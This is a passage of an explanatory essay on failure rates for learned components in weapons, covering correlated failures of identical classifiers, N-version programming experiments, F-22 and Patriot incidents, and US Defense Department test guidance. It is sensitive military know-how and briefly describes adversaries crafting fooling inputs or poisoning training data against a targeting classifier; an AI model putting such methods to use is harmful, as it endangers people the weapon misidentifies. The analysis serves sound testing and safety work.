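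Other parts of the munition do fail separately. If each munition also has a fuze with an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, one munition fails 5.95 per cent of the time. The table compares the chance that every munition in the salvo fails, calculated by multiplying that figure by itself, with the true chance if all the classifiers receive the same picture.

| Munitions fired | Chance that all fail, by multiplication | Chance that all fail, with a shared classifier |
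|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.95% | 5.95% |
| 2 | 0.35% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 1.01% |
| 4 | 0.001% | 1.00% |

The second munition is worth firing because it makes up for most fuze failures. The third and fourth add almost nothing, and no salvo, however large, brings the probability of failure below 1 per cent.

A planner can do better by changing the input to the later munitions, for example by sending them from another side or after the truck has moved. Engineers call this data diversity, which means giving identical software different inputs, such as readings from sensors in different places. It works when the classifier fails only on small groups of similar pictures, because a small change to the input is then likely to produce a picture that it gets right. It doesn't work on a truck that the classifier misreads from every side. Testers can find out which case applies by driving the truck past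 a camera repeatedly.

### A million copies for one hour

Daniels and Tudor use copies for another argument against failure rates. A statistician who assumes a constant rate would treat a million copies running for an hour each the same as one copy running for a million hours. They object that the million short runs give no confidence that the software will last for two hours, let alone for months.

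The objection is correct for anything that accumulates with use. A thousand Patriot batteries running for an hour each would not have revealed the fault that mattered at Dhahran. But one copy would need 114 years to reach a million hours, and if it stayed in one place, it would sample only that site's roads, vehicles and weather. Short runs on many copies cover more places but fewer of the stored states that a long run reaches.

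Testers can pool the results from different copies of a classifier with no stored state, provided that the copies receive different demands. One hundred cameras at 100 places, each filming 46 vehicles, produce 4,600 demands. If the classifier gets them all right and the places are a fair sample, its makers can claim a failure probability below 0.07 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If all 100 cameras hang on one gantry and film the same 46 vehicles, its makers can claim only a probability below about 6 per cent from the 4,600 results. A supplier that quotes "millions of fleet hours" should say where the fleet was, how long each copy ran without a restart, and how many of the hours overlapped.

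### Why separately built versions also fail together

One remedy for shared failures is to use different software. Aircraft and railway engineers have tried this since the 1970s with N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs from one specification and a voter takes the majority answer. They hoped the teams would make unrelated mistakes, so that they could multiply the programs' failure probabilities.

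Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that even teams with no contact would usually produce versions that fail together. They imagine a population of programmers who might write the program. For each demand x, θ(x) is the share of that population whose programs would fail on x. They call θ the intensity of coincident errors. Later writers call it the difficulty function because it is high where the problem is hard.

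The derivation has three steps:

- A customer picks one programmer at random. On a given demand x, that programmer's version fails with probability θ(x). Averaged over the operational profile, this gives the mean failure probability, E[θ].
- The customer picks a second programmer, independently of the first. On the same demand x, both versions fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x).
- Averaged over the operational profile, the chance that both fail on the next demand is the mean of θ². The mean of a square is always the square of the mean plus the variance.

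So

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Multiplying the two failure probabilities gives only the squared mean. It leaves out the variance, which is zero only if every demand that can occur is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each lands tails 40 per cent of the time under one condition and 60 per cent under another. The conditions are equally likely, and both coins are always under the same one. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26 per cent of the time instead of the 25 per cent that multiplying gives, although neither coin affects the other.

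The difference is much larger when failures are rare and concentrated. Each row of the next table has a mean failure probability of 1 per cent.

| Where versions fail | Two versions both fail | Two or more of three fail |
|---|---|---|
| On every demand, 1% of versions | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| On one demand in 10, 10% of versions | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| On one demand in 50, half of versions | 0.5% | 1% |
| On one demand in 80, 80% of versions | 0.8% | 1.12% |
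| On one demand in 100, all versions | 1% | 1% |

The last row gives the same result as identical copies. Voting doesn't help when half of all versions fail on the hard demands, and it makes the system worse when more than half do, because the majority is then usually wrong. Eckhardt and Lee found cases in which the failure probability was lowest with seven versions and rose when more were added.

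They also worked through a case that they thought realistic, where all versions succeed on the same 99 per cent or so of demands and no demand causes more than 10 per cent of versions to fail. The average version fails on about two demands in 10,000. Majority voting among five versions makes the system roughly 100 times more reliable, whereas it would be more than 100,000 times more reliable if the versions failed independently. Bringing the failure probability below one in a billion takes 17 versions, rather than the five that would be enough with independent failures. They chose the assumed figures themselves, since nobody had yet measured a difficulty function.

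The formula gives the average over all the pairs of programs a customer might pick. A particular pair may have failure regions that don't overlap. A customer who has both programs can test that pair, but someone planning to commission two programs can rely only on the average.

### Twenty-seven programs for launching an interceptor

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working from the same specification, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar echoes, checks them against 15 conditions (such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius), and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

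The students agreed not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Between May and September 1984, Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and checked the answers against a 28th program, which had already run on several million cases in an earlier project.

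The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on 9,656 of the million cases, or just under 1 per cent, and the average was about 700 failures. At these rates, if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 cases. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those cases eight programs failed at once. The result was 100.51 standard deviations from what independence predicts, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at 99 per cent confidence.

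One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. Another Virginia program failed on 71 cases, and two Irvine programs failed on all of those. Students having the same teachers can't explain these shared failures, because the programs came from different universities.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically sound but goes wrong when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of 0 degrees, and forgot to check for 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed every time the other did. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet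 Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that others had also made.

Separate versions were still better than copies. The eight programs that failed together were fewer than a third of the 27, whereas 27 copies of the worst program would have failed together 9,656 times. Voting among three versions cut the average failure rate from about 700 in a million to about 40, a 17-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. Daniels and Tudor cite a later analysis of the same data by Les Hatton, who estimated that three-version voting was five to nine times better and concluded that the gain was worth having when failure is expensive.

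### The argument over the experiment

The experiment angered supporters of N-version programming. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote and answer Algirdas Avizienis, the UCLA professor who had developed the method, and three of his former students. The critics complained mainly about quality. Avizienis wrote that the experiment measured only a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few for life-critical software.

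Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The students had already done their own testing, and the 200 tests only checked that each program was fit to enter the study. Knight and Leveson also doubted that more testing would have solved the problem, because people who write test cases are likely to overlook the same things as people who write programs. In a separate study of eight programs, Timothy Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind shared failures.

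The critics also cited a later UCLA study in which six teams wrote programs in six languages. Among the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that the study counted faults but did not test whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when the faults are different. In their own experiment, they had been puzzled to find programs failing together because of faults in apparently unrelated parts of the code. A NASA project with 20 programs, built by a method close to UCLA's, then measured failures as Knight and Leveson had and also rejected independence of failures.

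On this evidence, Knight and Leveson have the better case on independence, the only assumption they claimed to refute. Their critics could still have been right that better methods would reduce shared failures, because nobody had built the same program by both methods and compared the results. The experiment also covered only one problem, with programs of just 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson acknowledge that they don't know whether the result extends to other programs.

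The critics' definition of failure is more useful for a weapon than for a reactor. Joseph argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if several versions make the same mistake at once. Knight and Leveson counted any case where most versions failed, because a system that gives no answer has also failed. A reactor protection system that gives no answer is dangerous, but a munition that doesn't strike when two classifiers disagree has usually failed safely. Some civil systems already respond to disagreement in a similar way. In the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps, and a lasting difference between their outputs disconnects the system. On railways around Gothenburg, the signals turn red if two programs give different results.

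### Two classifiers instead of one

Independent versions used to be expensive. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have started to produce many implementations of one specification. A supplier can also get a second version of a classifier fairly easily by training again with another seed or a different network.

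Eckhardt and Lee's model suits trained classifiers better than programs written by people, because a computer can pick a training seed at random, but nobody can draw a programmer at random from everyone who might have written a program. A supplier can train 50 models with different random seeds and count how many get each picture wrong. This measures the difficulty function for that training process, which Eckhardt and Lee could only assume.

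The five models from the earlier illustration, which differed only in their seeds, misread 38, 3, 20, 35 and 9 of the 40 netted trucks. If their mistakes on netted trucks are otherwise unrelated, two of these models picked at random will both misread a netted truck about a quarter of the time. Netted trucks make up 0.8 per cent of the vehicles on road A, so both models fail on at least 0.2 per cent of demands, about 20 times the 0.01 per cent found by multiplying 1 per cent by 1 per cent. On the same assumption, a majority vote of all five would misread about 56 per cent of netted trucks, which is worse than the average model and far worse than model B, at 7.5 per cent. A buyer who knows which model handles nets best would do better to use that model, and voting makes more sense when this isn't known.

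Changing the network, the training pictures or the sensor should reduce the overlap in failures more than changing the seed. For two different development processes, the chance that both versions fail is the product of their mean failure probabilities plus the covariance of their difficulty functions. This covariance is smaller than the variance for a single process if different demands are hard for the two processes, and it can even be negative. A radar seeker and a camera are more likely to have a low covariance than two camera classifiers.

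Daniels and Tudor point out that dissimilar programs can't protect against a mistake in the requirements that every team received. Classifiers trained on the same labelled pictures have the same problem. If two suppliers train on the same public collection, and its labellers marked netted trucks as buses, both models will learn the mistake. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a related trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Adding the same netted trucks to every supplier's training set could have both effects.

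A buyer can measure how often two existing classifiers fail on the same pictures. Suppose each misclassifies 50 of the same 5,000 pictures. Unrelated mistakes would overlap on about 0.5 pictures on average. If the classifiers share 20 mistakes, each is wrong on 40 per cent of the pictures the other gets wrong, with a 95 per cent interval of about 26 to 55 per cent. This comparison is feasible at an error rate of 1 per cent but impossible for much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs, because the joint failures would be too rare to count.

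What the buyer gains also depends on how the two classifiers are used. Take two models that each fail on 1 per cent of demands and fail together on 0.5 per cent:

- If both run in every munition, and the munition strikes only when they agree, wrong strikes fall from 1 per cent of demands to 0.5 per cent or less. The munition also holds back on about 1 per cent of demands, when just one of the models is wrong.
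- If half the fleet runs one model and half runs the other, and all the munitions receive the same picture, the chance that all 100 fail drops from 1 to 0.5 per cent. The chance that at least 50 fail rises from 1 to 1.5 per cent.

The mixed fleet helps a commander who wants to avoid all the munitions failing at once, but not one who needs more than half of them to work.

### Eight aircraft at the date line

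*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes a fleet-wide failure of ordinary software. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Scharre's source is a retired Air Force major general's remark on CNN in February 2007, which is weaker evidence than an accident report, so the details may not be exact.

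All eight F-22s had the same software flaw before takeoff, but it had no effect until they reached the International Date Line. No amount of flying on one side of the line would have revealed it. All the aircraft then met the same rare input on the same flight. A planner who assumed that each aircraft had a small, independent chance of a computer failure would have thought a simultaneous shutdown practically impossible. Testers could have anticipated the date line, as Scharre says, but they didn't discover how the software reacted to it.

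A shared flaw doesn't always cause simultaneous failure. The Patriot batteries in 1991 shared a clock fault, but it caused a failure only in a battery that had been running for a long time. The F-22s failed together because they shared a route as well as software.

Scharre worries mainly about weapons that choose their own targets. He argues that a military should consider the damage all the weapons of one type could do before anyone stops them, because a flaw in one is likely to be in all. He points out that a loitering munition with a faulty seeker for finding radars can hit one wrong target, while an autonomous drone with the same seeker can keep attacking until it runs out of missiles. If 50 such drones each carried four missiles, one shared error could lead to 200 wrong strikes. If a human had to approve each strike, the operators could stop after the first few.

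Writers on military affairs have since repeated the warning. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* raises the prospect of "mass fratricide" if a host of autonomous systems malfunctioned together, and compares it to the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs drove the Dow Jones index down by nearly 10 per cent within minutes. The comparison is loose because that crash came from different programs reacting to each other, whereas identical copies can fail together without interacting.

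Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) describes a hypothetical classifier that labels a T-72 tank hostile with 89 per cent confidence, although a coalition partner is driving it, and stresses that the same error would occur wherever the model runs. It contrasts this with what it treats as the failure of a single Patriot battery, which shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 and killed its two crew. The contrast is doubtful because Patriots shot down a second friendly aircraft in the same war, which suggests that the problem, whether in the software, the procedures or the training, was not confined to one battery.

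An enemy can also make sure that the copies receive the same kind of input. ARI, an American group that advises Congress on AI policy, warns that an adversary who learns how a model reacts can design inputs that produce the wrong output, or corrupt the training data so that the model consistently misidentifies certain objects. The first attack depends on the model being deterministic. A frozen classifier is deterministic, although ARI, contrasting learned software with older weapons software, says that current AI systems "are not deterministic algorithms". If the classifier's answer varied at random, a camouflage pattern that worked once might not work again. Because the answer is fixed, an enemy who captures one munition can test patterns on it and then paint the best one on every truck.

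Scharre thinks people are less prone to shared failures because they are "idiosyncratic", and thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, however, students who worked alone still made the same mistakes far more often than chance would predict, and soldiers with the same training and the same faulty briefing may well do so too. But the experiment also supports Scharre's point, because no input caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail.

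None of these writers measures how often shared failures occur, and their argument doesn't show that identical weapons cause more harm on average. A fleet of copies that fail 1 per cent of the time makes half as many mistakes as a group of people who each fail 2 per cent of the time, over the same number of decisions. The case against the copies is that 100 wrong strikes in one hour can start a war or destroy a friendly unit, while 200 spread over several years probably will not.

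### One discovery and one fix

Sharing a failure region also has an advantage. If the classifier has a flaw that shows up once in 10,000 demands, one copy handling ten demands a day will take about 1,000 days on average to reveal it, while a hundred copies in different places will take about ten. The owner can then correct the weights once and send them to all 100 copies, whereas a lesson that one gunner learns has to be taught to every other gunner.

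Using different models gives up part of this benefit. If the owner spreads ten models over the 100 vehicles, and each model has its own equally rare flaw, each of the ten flaws takes about 100 days to find because only ten vehicles run the model that has it. The mixed fleet therefore improves more slowly than the uniform one, but it is better protected against many vehicles failing on the same day.

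The advantage depends on somebody noticing the failure. A cooling valve that stays shut sets off an alarm, but a truck that a camera records as a bus may go unnoticed. Small Wars Journal therefore calls for unalterable records of sensor data and model inputs, and for commanders to have the authority to switch off a model and return to manual procedures. Correcting the other copies also takes time. If the owner fires all 100 munitions in one salvo, the first failure comes too late to correct the other 99, and a munition sealed in a container may not receive new weights for months.

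Correcting a failure can also introduce a shared one. According to ARI, after the Tornado was shot down, the Army ordered Patriot crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch without deliberate human action. Later, a tactical director ordered launchers back to ready status as a preparation, either not knowing or not remembering that the system would then fire automatically. It fired at what turned out to be another friendly aircraft. Every crew under the new procedure could have made the same mistake.

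An owner can limit the damage from a faulty correction by trying it on a few copies before sending it to the rest. The trial reveals a fault only if those copies meet the demands on which the correction fails. New software tried on two F-22s would have seemed to work if neither had crossed the International Date Line.

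## What a failure rate can mean for a weapons classifier and for a controller

An army that buys munitions with a learned component will usually want to know the component's failure rate. That rate depends on what the testers count as one trial, and for a weapon there are several reasonable choices. The choice is fairly easy for a classifier, which labels camera images, and harder for a controller, which steers the munition.

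### Frame, vehicle or flight

Suppose a munition flies along a road and dives at the first vehicle it labels as a truck. Its classifier labels each vehicle in 60 frames, and the munition uses the majority label. A test team makes 100 flights without a warhead and works out from the recordings where the munition would have dived. Each flight passes one truck and four other vehicles, so the team has recordings of 500 vehicles in 30,000 frames.

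Glare makes the classifier mislabel 40 of the vehicles in 15 frames each, but the majority label is still right. The classifier mislabels ten more vehicles in all 60 frames. Four of these are trucks, each on a separate flight, so on those flights the munition finds no target. The other six are cars and buses labeled as trucks. They appear on four further flights, and on three of those flights the munition reaches a mislabeled vehicle before the real truck.

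| One trial | What counts as a failure | Failures | Trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A frame | Wrong label | 1,200 | 30,000 | 4% |
| A vehicle | Wrong majority label | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| A vehicle that is not a truck | Majority label is "truck" | 6 | 400 | 1.5% |
| A flight | Munition does not dive at the truck | 7 | 100 | 7% |
| A flight | Munition dives at another vehicle | 3 | 100 | 3% |

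All five rates come from the same weights and the same film. The per-frame failure rate is mostly useful to engineers tuning the network. If they fixed every glare error, that rate would fall by half, but the munition would still dive at the same vehicles.

A commander cares about the flights, because each flight is one opportunity to engage a target. But the flight rate depends on how busy the road is. If the munition misreads each other vehicle with probability e, there are n of them, and the truck is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence, then the chance of a wrong dive is

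1 − [1 − (1 − e)^(n+1)] / [(n + 1)e]

The formula assumes that misreadings are unrelated, and leaves out the few flights on which the munition misses the truck and carries on. With e at 1.5 per cent and four other vehicles, it gives 3 per cent, which is what the team found. With 50 other vehicles, it gives about 30 per cent. The classifier's error rate per vehicle is the same, but the munition has many more chances to pick the wrong vehicle before it reaches the truck.

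The rate per vehicle is therefore more useful to report, because a planner can combine it with the traffic on a particular road. It is also easier to measure. Three wrong dives in 100 flights give a 95 per cent interval of 0.6 to 8.5 per cent, and narrowing that interval takes many more flights.

### Why a controller's failures are harder to count

A drone's autopilot might be a neural network with frozen weights that issues 50 commands a second. Nobody can mark a single command right or wrong, because a steep turn may save the aircraft or crash it, depending on what follows. Engineers often train such controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a score for the result. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that testers can judge the individual choices of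 such a model only at the end of the task. The only general measure of its performance is therefore how often it succeeds, so each trial has to last for the whole task.

The controller also affects its own operational profile, because its commands move the aircraft. Retraining it therefore changes which inputs it receives as well as which inputs it fails on, whereas retraining a classifier changes only which inputs it fails on. Suppose version 1 of the autopilot never banks beyond 30 degrees in 1,000 hours, while version 2 reaches 50 degrees on every flight. Both may mishandle a bank of 45 degrees, but only version 2 will crash because of it, so version 1's 1,000 hours without a crash are no evidence that version 2 is safe.

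Testers must also decide how to measure exposure. Suppose the drone flies 400 half-hour sorties and crashes on four of them. That is 1 per cent per sortie, or 2 per cent per flying hour. It is also one crash in nine million control cycles, which sounds much better but describes the same four crashes. A planner now wants to send the drone on three-hour sorties, and the forecast depends on how the crashes happened:

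| Cause of the four crashes | Chance of a crash on a three-hour sortie |
|---|---|
| Faults during landing | 1%, as before |
| Faults equally likely at any moment in flight | About 6% |
| An error in the estimated position that grows with time | Unknown, and possibly close to 100% |

The last row is the Patriot's problem at Dhahran, and half-hour flights can't reveal how bad it becomes.

A rate per sortie is still sound under some fairly strict conditions:

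- The test sorties have the same length, phases, loads and weather as those in service.
- Each sortie begins in a state that occurs in service. If crews restart the autopilot before take-off, so do the testers. If crews leave it running between flights, the testers do that too.
- Nothing else carries over between sorties that would make one failure lead to the next.
- The weights stay the same throughout the test, and the buyer receives those weights.

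Under these conditions a sortie serves the same purpose as a simulated demand on a reactor, and 299 sorties without a crash support the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the crash rate is below 1 per cent per sortie.

Many designers add a safeguard called runtime assurance, in which a monitor hands control to a simpler and more dependable controller when the learned one seems unreliable. This makes the learned controller's failure count ambiguous. Suppose that on 30 of the 400 sorties the monitor took over and the drone landed safely, and that the learned controller caused all four crashes. The drone crashed on 1 per cent of sorties. Without the monitor, the learned controller might have crashed on anything from four to 34 sorties, or 1 to 8.5 per cent, because nobody knows how the other 30 would have ended. A buyer who moves the controller to an aircraft without the monitor can't rely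 on the 1 per cent figure.

Handing control to a person raises similar problems. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a team of experts analysed the whole control loop of a pilotless aircraft, flown by a neural network, before its flight tests. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear procedures for passing control between the person and the software. The team made 49 changes to the test procedures. Any failure rate measured afterwards would apply only to crews who follow the changed procedures.

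Simulated sorties can add trials, but only if the simulator reproduces the control loop. The department warns in the AI guidebook that testers may miss important failure modes unless they run the actual software on the intended operating system and processors. Errors in the simulated timing of sensor readings can also change how the system behaves.

### A claim written out in full

A supplier could state a failure rate for the truck classifier like this. The figures are invented.

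> Version 4.2 of the truck classifier, with weights frozen on 3 March 2026, runs in 8-bit arithmetic on the processor and camera of the production munition. One trial is one vehicle, other than a truck, passing through the camera's view, and the classifier fails if its majority label for the pass is "truck". The test team drew 60 sites at random from a list of 900, giving busier sites a proportionally higher chance, and filmed 20 vehicles at each. Nobody used these films to train the classifier or to choose between versions. The classifier failed on 12 of the 1,200 vehicles, or 1 per cent. Failures clustered by site, with a correlation of 0.05 between two vehicles at the same site, so the 1,200 trials carry about as much information as 615 independent ones. With 95 per cent confidence, the failure probability per vehicle is below 2 per cent. This bound covers traffic on paved roads in the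 northern region from April to October, by day and night, but not snow, smoke, or vehicles disguised to fool the classifier. All munitions carry the same weights. A second munition filmed every vehicle from another direction, and it mislabelled nine of the 12 vehicles that the first one mislabelled.

If the team had treated the 1,200 vehicles as independent, it would have claimed a limit of 1.6 per cent instead of 2. The difference is small because the team used many sites.

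Suppliers could easily omit the last paragraph of the claim, since it adds nothing to the rate, but a buyer who plans to fire two munitions at one target needs it. The chance that both misread the same vehicle is about 0.75 per cent, while multiplying their individual failure rates gives 0.01 per cent. Twelve misread vehicles are too few to estimate this chance precisely, and the 95 per cent interval for the nine in 12 runs from 43 to 95 per cent.

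A claim about a controller's failure rate would also need to include the length and phases of the sorties, the state in which each one started, and how often a backup or a person took over.

### What "99 per cent reliable" leaves out

A sales brochure might shorten all of this to "99 per cent reliable". The buyer would not know whether each trial was a frame, a vehicle or a flight, or which roads the claim covers. They also would not know how many trials there were, so they could not judge how far the true failure rate might be from 1 per cent.

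Even a buyer who knows that the trial was a vehicle and that the team filmed thousands of them may misjudge the weapon, because the phrase does not distinguish between kinds of mistake. Suppose 100 of the next 10,000 vehicles on a road are missile launchers, and that the classifier is right about 99 per cent of the launchers and 99 per cent of everything else:

| Vehicle | Labelled "launcher" | Labelled something else | Total |
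|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Anything else | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Half of the vehicles that the classifier labels as launchers are something else, so if the munition attacks every vehicle with that label, half of its attacks are mistakes. The classifier's precision, the share of its launcher labels that are correct, is 50 per cent, and its recall, the share of real launchers that it detects, is 99 per cent. A classifier that never labelled a vehicle as a launcher would also classify 99 per cent of these vehicles correctly. In the AI guidebook, the department gives the similar example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be extremely accurate but useless.

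The wrong figure in a contract can also make the weapon worse. The department describes a hypothetical chemical weapons detector whose maker earns more for a high chance of detecting an attack. The maker trains it to avoid missing attacks, with little regard for false alarms, and it may then give so many that troops can't use it. A contract for "99 per cent detection" of launchers would create the same incentive, and each false alarm could lead the weapon to attack a bus.

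### What the Pentagon asks its testers to do

Three US documents cover how to test such weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational tests, which check whether a system works in realistic use. The other two, guidebooks from 2025, advise government teams on tests during development. All three refer to Directive 3000.09, the department's 2023 policy on autonomy in weapons, which requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

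| Document | Are AI failures statistical? | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| DoD Manual 5000.101 | Models are "often complex and stochastic", and testers must use robust statistical analysis | Simulation should let testers replicate scenarios, with no rule for counting the repeats |
| AI guidebook | In part: errors often follow no predictable distribution, so average and worst-case performance need separate tests | Exact repeats may be impossible, because testers cannot always reproduce the model's input |
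| Autonomous systems guidebook | Yes, for planning: designed experiments, Bayesian methods and curves of failures over time | Exact repeats give some data on variability but do not cover enough conditions |
| Directive 3000.09 | By implication: the aim is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures | Nothing in its testing provisions, which require further tests after changes |

"Stochastic" means governed by chance, and one reason the manual gives for the word is that training several times on the same data may produce different models. That reason applies to the training procedure, but not to a model whose weights are frozen.

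Most of the sample claim corresponds to procedures in the manual. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that developers never see, consider the effects of compressing a model to fit different hardware, and record when and how often the developers train it. They may also measure how closely the test data match the real operating environment. The manual has no procedures that cover the claim's lines on clustered failures and identical copies. It also excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures for it mature, which leaves out many learned controllers.

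In its AI guidebook, the department takes a position close to that of Daniels and Tudor. It writes that software does not wear out, that the discovery of its defects does not fit traditional failure-rate models, and that errors in machine learning are similarly unpredictable in timing and size. This is a good reason not to use the models that engineers apply to worn bearings, but a team can still count failures. If it draws vehicles independently and at random, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution, however irregular the failure region is.

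The department's warning applies more strongly to interpolation. Testers can try a physical weapon at 500 and 1,500 metres and estimate its performance at 1,000, because its performance usually changes smoothly between test points. A classifier may be right at both distances and wrong between them. The department therefore recommends designed experiments to measure average performance and a deliberate search for failures, or red-teaming, to find the worst case. Testers must keep the two sets of results separate. If a red team finds 30 pictures that fool the classifier in 200 attempts, it has not measured a failure rate of 15 per cent, because it was looking for failures.

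The autonomous systems guidebook also recommends plotting major failures, losses of control and wrong decisions over time, as engineers do when they track hardware reliability during development. A programme manager can use the curve to judge whether the work is on schedule. But the curve covers a series of versions, so it can't replace a test of the one the army receives. The department also cautions that most models used for this kind of tracking do not account for changes in the environment.

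US policy may have changed since these documents came out. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envision systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it. A Spanish version of the report, Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, adds that a presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That period ended in early September, so a buyer should check which version of Directive 3000.09 is in force. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) argues for updating the definitions and describes disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. The definitions matter to testers because they determine which weapons must go through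 the directive's reviews.

### Comparing versions and forecasting errors

A failure rate is useful for comparing two versions of a classifier on the same vehicles. Suppose version 4.2 misreads 12 of the 1,200 vehicles and version 4.3 misreads six, correcting eight of the old mistakes and making two new ones. Two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about 11 per cent of the time, so halving the error count is only moderate evidence of an improvement. The ranking also holds only for the traffic in the test.

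The rate can also forecast the average number of errors in the mission that the claim describes. If the classifier screens 2,000 non-truck vehicles a month, and a person checks every vehicle it labels a truck, the commander should expect about 20 false labels a month and plan for 40, the number at the upper limit of 2 per cent. Errors cluster by site, so some months will be worse than others.

### One engagement, a salvo, a new theatre

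The chance of failure in a particular engagement can be much higher than this rate. Suppose that 24 of the 1,200 vehicles carried loads under tarpaulins, and that ten of the 12 mistakes were among them. The classifier then failed on 42 per cent of vehicles with tarpaulins and 0.2 per cent of the rest. An operator who can see a tarpaulin should use the 42 per cent rate. The 1 per cent rate is reasonable only for someone who knows nothing about the next vehicle except that it comes from the traffic the claim covers.

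Nor can a planner multiply the rate by itself for a salvo, because identical copies tend to misread the same vehicle.

Moving the weapon to a new theatre can change its failure rate even though the hardware and the weights stay the same. In the earlier example with three kinds of scene, a change in the mix alone multiplied the rate. War also changes what people use a weapon for. The department notes that the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, was designed to hit fixed targets such as buildings, but crews worked out how to use it against moving vehicles. Those crews could adapt as they went, whereas testers have to find out whether an autonomous weapon still works in a new role.

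If the new theatre has new kinds of scene, the team needs new trials, because reweighting the old rates is not enough. It can detect the change early by comparing the pictures the weapon now receives with those in the test, without labelling any of them. The department recommends this kind of monitoring for drift, a fall in performance as conditions change.

### How the four positions judge these uses

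Daniels and Tudor would reject a failure rate for the autopilot because it stores information from one cycle to the next. The truck classifier is closer to the memoryless logic they exempted, since its vote starts afresh with each vehicle. They would still insist on restarting the count for version 4.3.

The sample claim follows Ladkin and Littlewood's advice most closely, because it names a population and draws trials from it. But they also insist that the inputs in use match those in the test exactly, and wartime traffic rarely will, because civilians leave, fuel runs short, and the enemy starts to hide trucks under whatever cover has worked before. On a strict reading, a peacetime test supports a failure rate for peacetime roads and very little else.

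An assessor who treats probability as a measure of ignorance can also state how much worse they think the classifier might do in wartime, widen the limit accordingly, and give odds for a single engagement based on what the operator can see. But the wider limit depends partly on the assessor's judgement, so a buyer should ask how much of it came from the films.

Machine-learning engineers would recognise 12 mistakes in 1,200 as an ordinary test error, and they routinely use test error to compare versions of a classifier. Their usual error bars account for sampling variation but not for a move to a different theatre of war. They can't score the autopilot on stored recordings, so they have to fly the drone to test it.
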